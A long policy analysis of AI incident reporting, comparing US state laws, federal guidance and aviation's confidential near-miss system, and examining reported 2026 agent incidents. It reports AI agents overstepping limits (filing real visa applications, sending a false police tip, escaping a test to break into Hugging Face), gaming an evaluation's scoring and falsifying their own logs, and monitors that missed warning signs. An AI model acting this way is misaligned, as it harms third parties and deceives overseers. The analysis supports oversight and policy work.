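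If the invoice agent obeys hidden white text and pays a fraudster, the event is not primarily a control incident under this definition, because an attacker directed the agent. It would be a control incident if the agent's practice ledger failed to load and the agent decided by itself to pay a real supplier from the real bank account. The distinction helps engineers, who would fix the two faults differently, but the customer loses the money in both cases.

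The federal guidance could eventually become enforceable under state law. All three state laws let the responsible agency accept a federal standard, even a guidance document, in place of the state's own reporting rules if the standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal document instead of the state's rules would break state law if it failed to comply with that document. The October guidance would need a much firmer duty to report before a state could reasonably accept it, and Illinois would also require independent audits.

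### Anthropic's disclosures and the three clocks

The disclosures that prompted the White House's demand show how long an incident can go unnoticed. In one case, Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October, about five months after the first applications.

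In the other case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticized a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

Each incident has three dates: when it happened, when the developer detected it, and when the developer told someone else. Hoefer's dates for the Philadelphia tip show that most of the delay came before detection, but reporting laws mostly regulate the time after it. Suppose, using made-up dates that fit his account, that the model sent the tip on July 20, Anthropic noticed on September 28 and the police heard on October 2. Detection took 70 days and notification took four. If the tip had been a reportable incident, Anthropic would have met California's deadline with eleven days to spare and missed New York's by one day.

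If detection took the same 70 days, a company that used all the time the law allows would report after 85 days in California, where the deadline is 15 days, and after 73 days in New York, where it is 72 hours. New York's stricter deadline would shorten the total delay by only 14%. If the company halved its detection time, it would report after 50 days even under California's rule. A legislature that wants earlier reports would therefore achieve more by making companies monitor their agents better than by shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

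It isn't practical to count a reporting deadline from the incident itself, because developers can't report what they don't know about. But the date of detection is easy to dispute. OpenAI has acknowledged that it noticed irregular activity in May, well before the Hugging Face intrusion became public in July, and that could count as a discovery or as just a puzzling log entry. New York and Illinois handle this better than California does. They count from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't extend the deadline by postponing its formal conclusion.

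Report forms should ask when the developer discovered the incident, because the reporting deadline depends on that date. The state laws require a report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but not the date of discovery. Agencies can add the question to their forms without new legislation.

Neither of these Anthropic incidents appears to meet the state triggers. The visa applications hurt nobody, and no injuries have been reported from the police tip. If officers acting on the tip had injured someone, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury, even though the model's behavior would have been the same. Under such a rule, the government learns about a fault only if it happens to cause harm.

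### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for a think tank on AI governance, proposes changes to both the state and EU rules. Kara observes that the public learned about the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and voluntary disclosures. He makes seven recommendations:

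- Require reports of near misses as well as incidents.
- Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of the most serious cases.
- Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to the agent and its developer.
- Specify which data developers must keep.
- Try out safe harbors, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
- Require plans to fix the failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

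The near-miss proposal would do the most to close the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed. Extending the rules to internal use matters more in Europe, because the state laws already cover internal use in principle and their main shortcoming is the level of harm they require.

Better tracing and record-keeping could shorten the time it takes to identify the developer responsible for an incident, which present laws neglect. When Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, it didn't know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI made the connection days later. If agents carried a reliable identifier, the victim could contact the developer the same day. Identifiers would work less well against agents that steal credentials or run on open-weight models, so they would do more to speed up reporting by honest companies than to expose dishonest ones.

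The last recommendation deals with what happens after a report arrives. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or regular sharing of lessons between developers. The state laws allow agencies to pass reports to other parts of government, but they don't provide for sharing lessons with rival developers whose test environments have the same weakness. A company could also comply with the reporting duty without fixing the fault it reported.

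### Burden, over-reporting and secrecy

A broader duty would take companies time. Once all the state laws are in force, one event could require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, and the deadlines do not all match. Companies could reasonably object to this duplication, but they have less reason to object to the reports themselves, which under the state laws consist of a few facts and "a short and plain statement". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three state laws, describes their shared rules as an effective national standard. A common form that developers could send to every agency would remove most of the remaining duplication.

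Too many reports would be a more serious problem. Companies have already logged tens of thousands of mostly harmless incidents with agents. If a broader law brought in 20,000 reports a year and 20 of them described something grave, an analyst who read 20 reports a day would see a grave one about every 50 working days and might well be skimming by then. Short deadlines add to the number of reports, because a company with only 72 hours to decide will report doubtful cases to be safe. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make to implement SB 53.

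A sensible response is to set different deadlines for different events. Developers could report escapes from a test environment within days and minor control failures in a quarterly table. The state laws already provide a channel for the table, because they require large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Those summaries cover assessments rather than events, but a legislature could add a count of control incidents with little extra work for anyone. A jump from 40 incidents to 400 would give officials a reason to ask questions, even if no single incident deserved a report.

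Companies and lawmakers have both given reasons to keep incident reports secret. Companies fear the lawsuits McGregor described, and Hoefer adds that a candid report could also help regulators and prosecutors. California's legislature found that publishing reports could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. All three states therefore exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Safe harbors would go further by limiting how officials or plaintiffs could use a report. They may well be worth trying for near misses, where there is no victim to compensate. A safe harbor for reports of deaths would be much harder to justify, because it could protect the company by making it harder for the victim's family to get compensation.

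Advocates of openness object that confidential reports leave the public relying on the companies, as it did before the laws. The yearly summaries will help only a little. No state has to produce one before California's begin on January 1, 2027, so the laws have not yet led to an official count of reports received. California's summary will go to the legislature and the governor, and it will combine incidents and omit companies' names.

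Reports will be difficult to keep anonymous because there are so few frontier developers. If California received two reports in a year and described either in any detail, readers could probably guess which company it concerned, so officials may be tempted to publish little more than the number of reports. They could still describe the fault without naming the company, the victim or the date. For example, other laboratories would know what to check if they read that "an agent reached the internet through a service that downloads software packages."

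## Near misses, confidential reports and lessons from other industries

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of that failure, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

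A law like California's SB 53 would not have required a report about the United flight, because nobody was hurt.

### Why near misses matter and why people hide them

Harmless events are much more common than harmful ones. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

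Suppose a fault in the invoice agent causes 100 near misses a year and one loss for every 300 near misses. A loss would then be recorded only about once every three years, while there would be 25 near-miss reports after three months if people reported them all. The real ratio for AI is unknown, so the advantage of recording near misses could be much smaller.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, asks developers who train and test agents to notify the government of incidents and share information publicly. Hoefer adds that the guidance covers control near misses, which create an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. For example, the invoice agent might try to pay a real supplier during a test but fail because its bank password has expired.

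Near misses are easy to hide because often only the people involved know about them. Wei and Heim found that people in other industries stay silent because they fear retaliation or damage to their reputations, and that these fears persist even when reports are anonymous. Individuals and companies also worry about lawsuits. Regulators may prefer not to ask for reports, because receiving many could make them look bad.

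### How the aviation system handles a report

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting program in 1975. According to NASA's paper *ASRS*, the FAA soon recognized that its power to punish people would discourage them from reporting, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and its researchers wanted the data on human error. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding. The analysts include pilots and retired air traffic controllers, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

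Anyone can report a safety problem to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It received 8,846 reports in February 2026, 53% of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Most of the rest came from other pilots and flight attendants.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies 500 feet too low. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a guidance circular, describe what happens to the pilot's report:

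1. The pilot fills in a form. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details, and the account of the event goes below it.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the name still attached. Reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.
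3. An analyst may telephone the pilot to ask for more detail.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the pilot or other people in the report.
5. Analysts combine reports about the same event, add selected ones to a public database and destroy the originals. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

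The pilot gets two kinds of protection. The FAA does not ask NASA for the report and may not use it in an enforcement case, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA might also learn about the low flight from radar records. In that case it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if:

- the violation was inadvertent
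- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have noticed it

The pilot proves the last point by showing the FAA the stamped strip. NASA doesn't have to confirm anything and no longer has the pilot's name. The waiver covers only FAA penalties, so it would not stop a passenger from suing.

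When a report describes a hazard that someone could remove, ASRS sends the responsible organization an alert without names. It issues bulletins for urgent problems and "For Your Information" notices for others, and discusses some of them in a monthly call with the FAA. NASA can't order anyone to act. In 2023 it sent a notice about confusing pavement markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for one in use.

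By April 2026, ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits crews to essential duties during takeoff, landing and other critical parts of a flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so they can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

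### Why the same model struggled on the railroads

The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system and also asked NASA to run it. Only 23 of 800 US railroad companies (about 3%) took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. In aviation, by contrast, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA through its reporting systems.

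These percentages are not directly comparable, because one counts companies and the other counts events. A few large railroads could also employ a large share of the workers. But 3% is low enough to show that NASA's reputation and a promise of confidentiality do not guarantee participation. A pilot can send a report to NASA without involving the airline, but the railroad system needed companies to join. An AI reporting system that relies on developers to join voluntarily could have the same problem.

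Fear of lawsuits discourages reporting in medicine. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Physicians may not act as they said they would in the survey.

### What nine industries suggest for AI

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices that the designers of any reporting system must make. ASRS and California's SB 53 differ on nearly all of them.

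| Design choice | Main options | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, other outsiders or governments | Mostly aviation workers, to NASA | Developers, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Mainly safety |
| Stage of the risk | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
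| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then deleted | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | Review and a yearly anonymized summary |

The first choice in designing a reporting system is whether it should serve learning or accountability, and this affects most of the other choices. A system can in theory pursue both, but Wei and Heim found few that do, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an office that may fine them. A government that wants both learning and accountability may therefore need two systems.

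For severe harm, the study favors mandatory reports, which usually go to a regulator that can act on them. It suggests a brief first report that the company can amend after investigating. Mandates can change behavior, at least in cybersecurity. When US states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies failed to report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

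Voluntary reporting suits near misses and flaws, because knowledge of them is scattered among many people and nobody can easily check who has kept quiet. Wei and Heim favor having companies and their employees send these reports to an agency without regulatory power, since it can't punish them. Complaints from the public may do more good with a regulator, which can force a company to fix its product.

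Many users would not think to contact a government agency. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. A business whose AI agent almost pays a forged invoice will probably call the firm that sold it the agent. If that firm has no routine for passing reports on, the developer of the underlying model may never hear about the problem.

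Wei and Heim did not compare the full costs and benefits of these systems, so their study is more useful for choosing a design than for deciding whether AI needs such a system.

### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

AI developers already have a private channel for sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement among the industry body's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The paper distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. If an agent escapes from a test environment, incident response means stopping it and repairing the damage. Incident reporting means formally notifying the government because the event meets a set definition. Information sharing means telling other developers how the agent got out, ideally before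 the same thing happens to them.

The members signed the agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and autonomous action

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as improving tests or detecting attacks. Near misses have no category of their own, but many would fit one of the three existing categories.

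Outsiders can check very little beyond these terms. The Forum describes the first year as promising and credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it does not identify them or say how many exchanges took place. NASA deletes reporters' names and still publishes monthly counts of reports and alerts, so confidentiality alone doesn't explain these omissions. The Forum could publish how many items its members shared in each category, and how many led to a change, without revealing any vulnerabilities.

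The Forum thinks near misses should generally be reported through voluntary channels, because broad mandatory rules would overwhelm regulators with reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members have an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow, but Wei and Heim also found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, which gives the argument some support beyond the industry's own claims.

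The agreement's main weakness is that a warning shared among six companies may not reach a seventh, such as xAI or Moonshot AI. The TWA crash exposed the same weakness in aviation. The Frontier Model Forum hopes to include other developers and is exploring how to share appropriate information with governments, but it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026.

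GovAI would make developers report near misses to regulators. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would go further by requiring developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, and to report any event that weakened a claim in it within 24 hours. If a developer had claimed that its agents could not leave the test environment, it would have to report even one harmless escape. This avoids having to define every kind of near miss in advance. But it would give developers a reason to make fewer and vaguer claims, unless a regulator could reject a weak case.

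### NIST's workshop on incident management

The May workshop brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. NIST published its report on the event, IR 8621, on November 2. It collects participants' views on current practice, gaps in preparation and response, and who should be responsible for what. NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), describes two kinds of incident: attacks on AI systems, and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

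NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a workshop presentation, describes separate plans for attacks and harmful malfunctions. Cybersecurity teams already have procedures for attacks, which NIST can update. NIST planned new recommendations for harmful malfunctions because they may involve no intruder to remove or stolen password to change.

According to the announcement, future work includes NIST's main guide to cybersecurity incidents, help for model developers preparing for incidents, monitoring and evidence collection, and information sharing. NIST also wants to clarify how responsibility is divided among developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users. This would help with the invoice agent, where each of the three could assume another was keeping the records.

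The announcement does not commit NIST to a confidential channel like NASA's. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), another workshop presentation, suggested one that would remove the names of engineers and whistleblowers, alongside a mandatory federal repository of reports that officials could investigate. This combination is close to the two-system arrangement that Wei and Heim's findings support.

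### Candor and accountability

Suppose the invoice agent almost pays a forged bill in March. An engineer at the firm writes a memo saying that the filter ignores calendar invitations, that the team knew this in February, and that managers postponed the fix to meet a release date. Another company that reads the memo can test its own agent the same day. But if the firm's agent pays a fraudster in June, the memo will help the customer prove that the firm had known about the danger since February. It could also help a prosecutor if the firm had told customers that the filter was complete.

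A cautious lawyer would delete the part about February and the release date. Engineers could still use the memo to find the fault, but they would no longer learn from it why nobody had fixed it, which may be the more useful lesson.

Immunity deals with this problem by removing the penalty, but it binds only whoever grants it. A regulator can waive its own fines, while blocking private lawsuits would usually take a statute. Immunity also needs limits, and the FAA's limits suit individual pilots better than companies. A developer running thousands of agents could easily break the same rule twice in five years, so copying the FAA's five-year condition might soon exclude every large developer from immunity. Without such a condition, a company could keep making the same mistake and report it each time to avoid a fine.

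Under a confidentiality rule, the agency knows who sent the report but does not tell others, so investigators can ask further questions and notice if one company keeps having the same problem. But the company has to trust the agency and the courts. The public-records exemptions in the state AI laws keep reports from journalists but may not stop a judge from ordering their release in a lawsuit. Wei and Heim advise policymakers to settle in advance whether courts can obtain incident reports.

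De-identification gives stronger protection, because an agency cannot leak or hand over a name it has destroyed. But investigators can no longer contact the reporter, and anonymous claims are harder to check. ASRS reduces these problems by combining all three methods. NASA keeps each report confidential while analysts may still need to call the reporter, then deletes the name. The FAA waives some penalties if it learns about the event from another source.

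The FAA's protection also covers the report but not the event itself, so the agency can still act on radar records. An AI law could likewise keep a near-miss report out of court while leaving the company's ordinary logs and emails available to the customer. This seems a fair compromise, but Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. A law that protects near-miss reports should therefore also require companies to preserve the logs behind them.

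### Where the aviation comparison fails

McGregor attributes aviation's success to a blameless culture that treats a first failure as a chance to learn, and wants the same for AI. A blameless approach is easier to accept for a tired pilot than for a company that skipped a test to save money. Most ASRS reports come from individuals, whereas the AI laws and the Forum's agreement rely on companies to report. A channel for AI engineers would be closer to the aviation model, but Wei and Heim point out that labor unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programs, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

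There are also too few frontier developers for de-identification to work well. Suppose a report contains two details, each of which fits half the possible sources. About 2,500 of 10,000 pilots would match both details, but only one or two of six AI companies would. Removing more detail would protect the company better but make the report less useful to everyone else.

Trade secrets are a further obstacle to sharing incident reports in AI. Airlines compete, but they use the same airports and many of the same aircraft, so a report about a confusing chart reveals little about an airline's business. An account of how an AI agent got past its safeguards could show a rival how the developer builds those safeguards. Wei and Heim note that AI developers have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data, some of which others might need in order to learn from an incident.

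Models also change faster than airports. A painted X in the wrong place will confuse pilots until somebody moves it, but a developer may replace a faulty model within months. A report that only lists the prompts that fooled one model will soon be out of date, but an explanation of why the monitoring software missed an escape could remain useful for years, because the next model may run under the same software.

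Developers may also distrust the agency that receives their reports. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a voluntary national reporting hub, probably at NIST, modeled partly on the FAA's system. Like NASA, NIST is not a regulator, but its center for testing AI now reports informally to the White House. After the government restricted Fable 5, a developer could reasonably fear that a frank report would lead to more restrictions.

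A promise not to punish AI developers might not be enough to persuade them to report faults. The pilots who reported the markings in Los Angeles lost nothing when the airport moved the X, but a developer that reports a dangerous fault in its own model may have to withdraw the model, which could cost far more than a fine.

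## Investigating a serious incident

A report that an AI agent has done something dangerous rarely explains why. Investigators have to preserve the evidence, reconstruct the events and look for the causes. They also need to check that the fix works and warn others who could make the same mistake.

Suppose the invoice agent pays a real supplier during a test because its practice ledger failed to load. The firm first copies the agent's logs, because restarting the test might erase them. Engineers use the logs to work out what the agent read, what it tried and when the money left. They discover that it had the password to the real bank account, which explains how it could pay. An investigator would also ask who gave it the password and why nobody noticed the payment for a week. The firm removes the password, then makes the ledger fail again and watches what the agent does. It then tells the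 supplier, the bank and other companies that build such agents.

### The ten federal practices

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA organizes this work into five stages and ten practices, all voluntary.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organization and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors |
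| Respond | Collect, keep and analyze evidence; limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but companies that deploy such agents can also use the practices.

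The practices cover control incidents, in which an agent breaches its operator's limits without being instructed to, and control near misses. These limits can be implicit, so paying test bills from the real account would be a breach even if the invoice firm had no written rule against it.

NSA (2026) announced the guidance by describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The guidance also covers an escape that staff stop in time, but a company that read only the announcement might ignore one.

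How much an investigator can find out depends heavily on what the company did before the incident. The agencies advise companies to set criteria for judging an incident's severity, run drills, open a channel for outside reports, and work with independent auditors and evaluators. They have left further work on severity scores for later, so each company still decides for itself which incidents are serious.

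*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance also warns against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor and restrain models during testing, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies also want executives to be more involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks.

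### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, three months before the federal practices came out. The case is still a good test of those practices because OpenAI published a technical report with dates for most of the stages.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent communicating with others and using the internet without permission |
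| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test does not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal service. They take it offline and preserve its storage |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
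| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool raises another alert at OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

On July 17, OpenAI was asking, as a possible victim, about a break-in that its own agents had carried out. It connected the break-in to its agents nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after the June alert. The monitoring tool had worked in June, and responders had traced the alert to the right test, but they misjudged its importance. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet recognize the significance of the agents' communication. A rule that certain kinds of activity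 always stop a test might have corrected that judgment, but better monitoring software would not have.

The restart on July 7 also shows why recovery is a separate stage. OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about and reported a flaw to the affected software's maker. A day after testing resumed, agents escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw. Fixing known flaws does not show that an environment is secure, so the seventh federal practice, verifying containment before restarting, should include having people attack the repaired environment.

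Preserved evidence eventually linked the two investigations. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login credentials in files they had saved. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Until then, each company had only part of the evidence. If OpenAI had deleted those files while cleaning up, the two investigations would have been harder to connect.

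OpenAI stopped the hacking test soon after the July 19 alert, but took longer to shut down all work with the family of research models involved. It reported by July 23 that it had done so, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version that was still running. A company that orders a shutdown therefore needs to check that everything has stopped.

OpenAI was much slower to notify the victim of another break-in. In June, its agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency, and OpenAI learned of this in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government email inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The eighth practice, coordinating with affected parties, is much easier if a company has decided in advance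 whom to contact.

### The terms of the outside inquiry

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers examine how its agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked with them under contract. They published their findings on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also set out the terms:

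- **Time:** six days at OpenAI, over three visits. The original plan was for two days.
- **Money:** no fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.
- **Period:** June 26 to July 13, chosen by OpenAI. Almost everything they read dated from July 7 or later.
- **Questions:** seven, fixed in the agreement. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed.
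- **Evidence:** about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.
- **Publication:** OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators could describe the general terms of the inquiry.

Using its right to redact, OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts, compared with over 100 in the private version, and removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is valuable because readers cannot check the removed material themselves.

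OpenAI did not let the investigators run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. The company had blocked access to it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's computer systems, so they had to ask for data and rely on OpenAI to find it.

### What the inquiry established

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with each other, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

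The inquiry also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, early accounts held that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could cheat it. This affects the fix, because hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive.

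The test itself had contributed. Its creators estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the way the test requires, so agents given one of these programs had a strong incentive to look for a way to cheat.

The investigators also checked whether the transcripts were complete. They chose 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out a gap of a few percent. If 3% of the roughly 63,000 messages, or nearly 1,900, came from agents missing from the transcripts, there would still be about a 5% chance of tracing all 100 in the sample (0.97^100). But the sample does make it unlikely that OpenAI had left out the agents behind a large share of the messages.

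Logs are the most reliable evidence in most software investigations, but here the agents under investigation had also falsified parts of them. The investigators estimate that this affected about 7% of the transcripts, though every case they found was small and easy to spot. They found no agent that had successfully erased the evidence afterward, but they couldn't rule it out.

### When AI reads the evidence

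People could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in the time available. Many ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for a single transcript and about 100 working years for all of them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then tried to check samples. They report that the agents made errors that took some time to catch, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They believe a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

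GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described an agent's malicious and deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious or deceptive. They didn't notice it lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have.

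Future investigators could reduce this problem by having models from several developers read the same transcripts. They could also plant events in the transcripts and check whether the models find them. If a model finds 45 of 50 planted deceptions, it probably misses about one in ten similar ones. This test would give an estimate of the model's reliability, but it wouldn't show how often the model misses deceptions subtler than the planted ones.

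### What OpenAI's own report adds

OpenAI's account covers more time and more systems than the outside inquiry. It starts with the first signs in May and includes the agents' break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, which continued until July 19. OpenAI also gives the dates of the missed alerts and admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Outsiders would have struggled to find any of this without the company's help.

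OpenAI's explanation of the causes is less convincing. It attributes the agents' behavior to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that led other agents astray. But none of these conditions was rare in that environment. Around a third of the test's targets were impossible, agents had been exchanging messages since May, and OpenAI values persistence in its models. Johnson notes that in the same summer, Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that models had escaped from tests and hacked real organizations or websites. METR had documented 44 cases of agents at major developers acting against their users' intentions.

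OpenAI's report focuses on technical lessons, and the company says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The report therefore does not fully explain why the people who saw the June alert let the test continue. They may have been tired, worried about delaying a release, or without the authority to stop the test, and each cause would need a different remedy.

The company says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues also think that the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not investigate this. Even if both are right, the problem remains, because testing a model's full hacking ability requires switching those filters off.

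Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI drew partly on the outside inquiry for its own report. According to Redwood Research, the outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task. OpenAI also hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. These experts worked with OpenAI's lawyers, which can help a company keep experts' working papers out of court. That may be a sensible precaution, but readers have only OpenAI's summary of what the experts confirmed.

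### A precedent, or too confined to be independent?

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them access nine days after it realized that its agents were responsible, while it was still investigating. It then invited them back twice to fix gaps they had pointed out. During the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received a much broader set.

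The extra time improved the results. Until the third visit, the investigators thought a recurring term in the messages meant a phase of a project, when it was actually an agent's name. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they might have published that mistake and any others they had made from the smaller set of transcripts.

However, OpenAI kept control of what could have embarrassed it most. It chose a period that left out the warning signs in May and the later break-in to its own systems. The agreed questions excluded whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, and whether OpenAI had responded well or planned the right repairs. The outsiders could reconstruct events well, but they could examine the causes only in part and could not check the repairs.

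METR also has something to lose by offending a developer, since Wijk and colleagues write that its work depends on good relationships with companies. They knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, but readers can't tell how the report would have differed without it.

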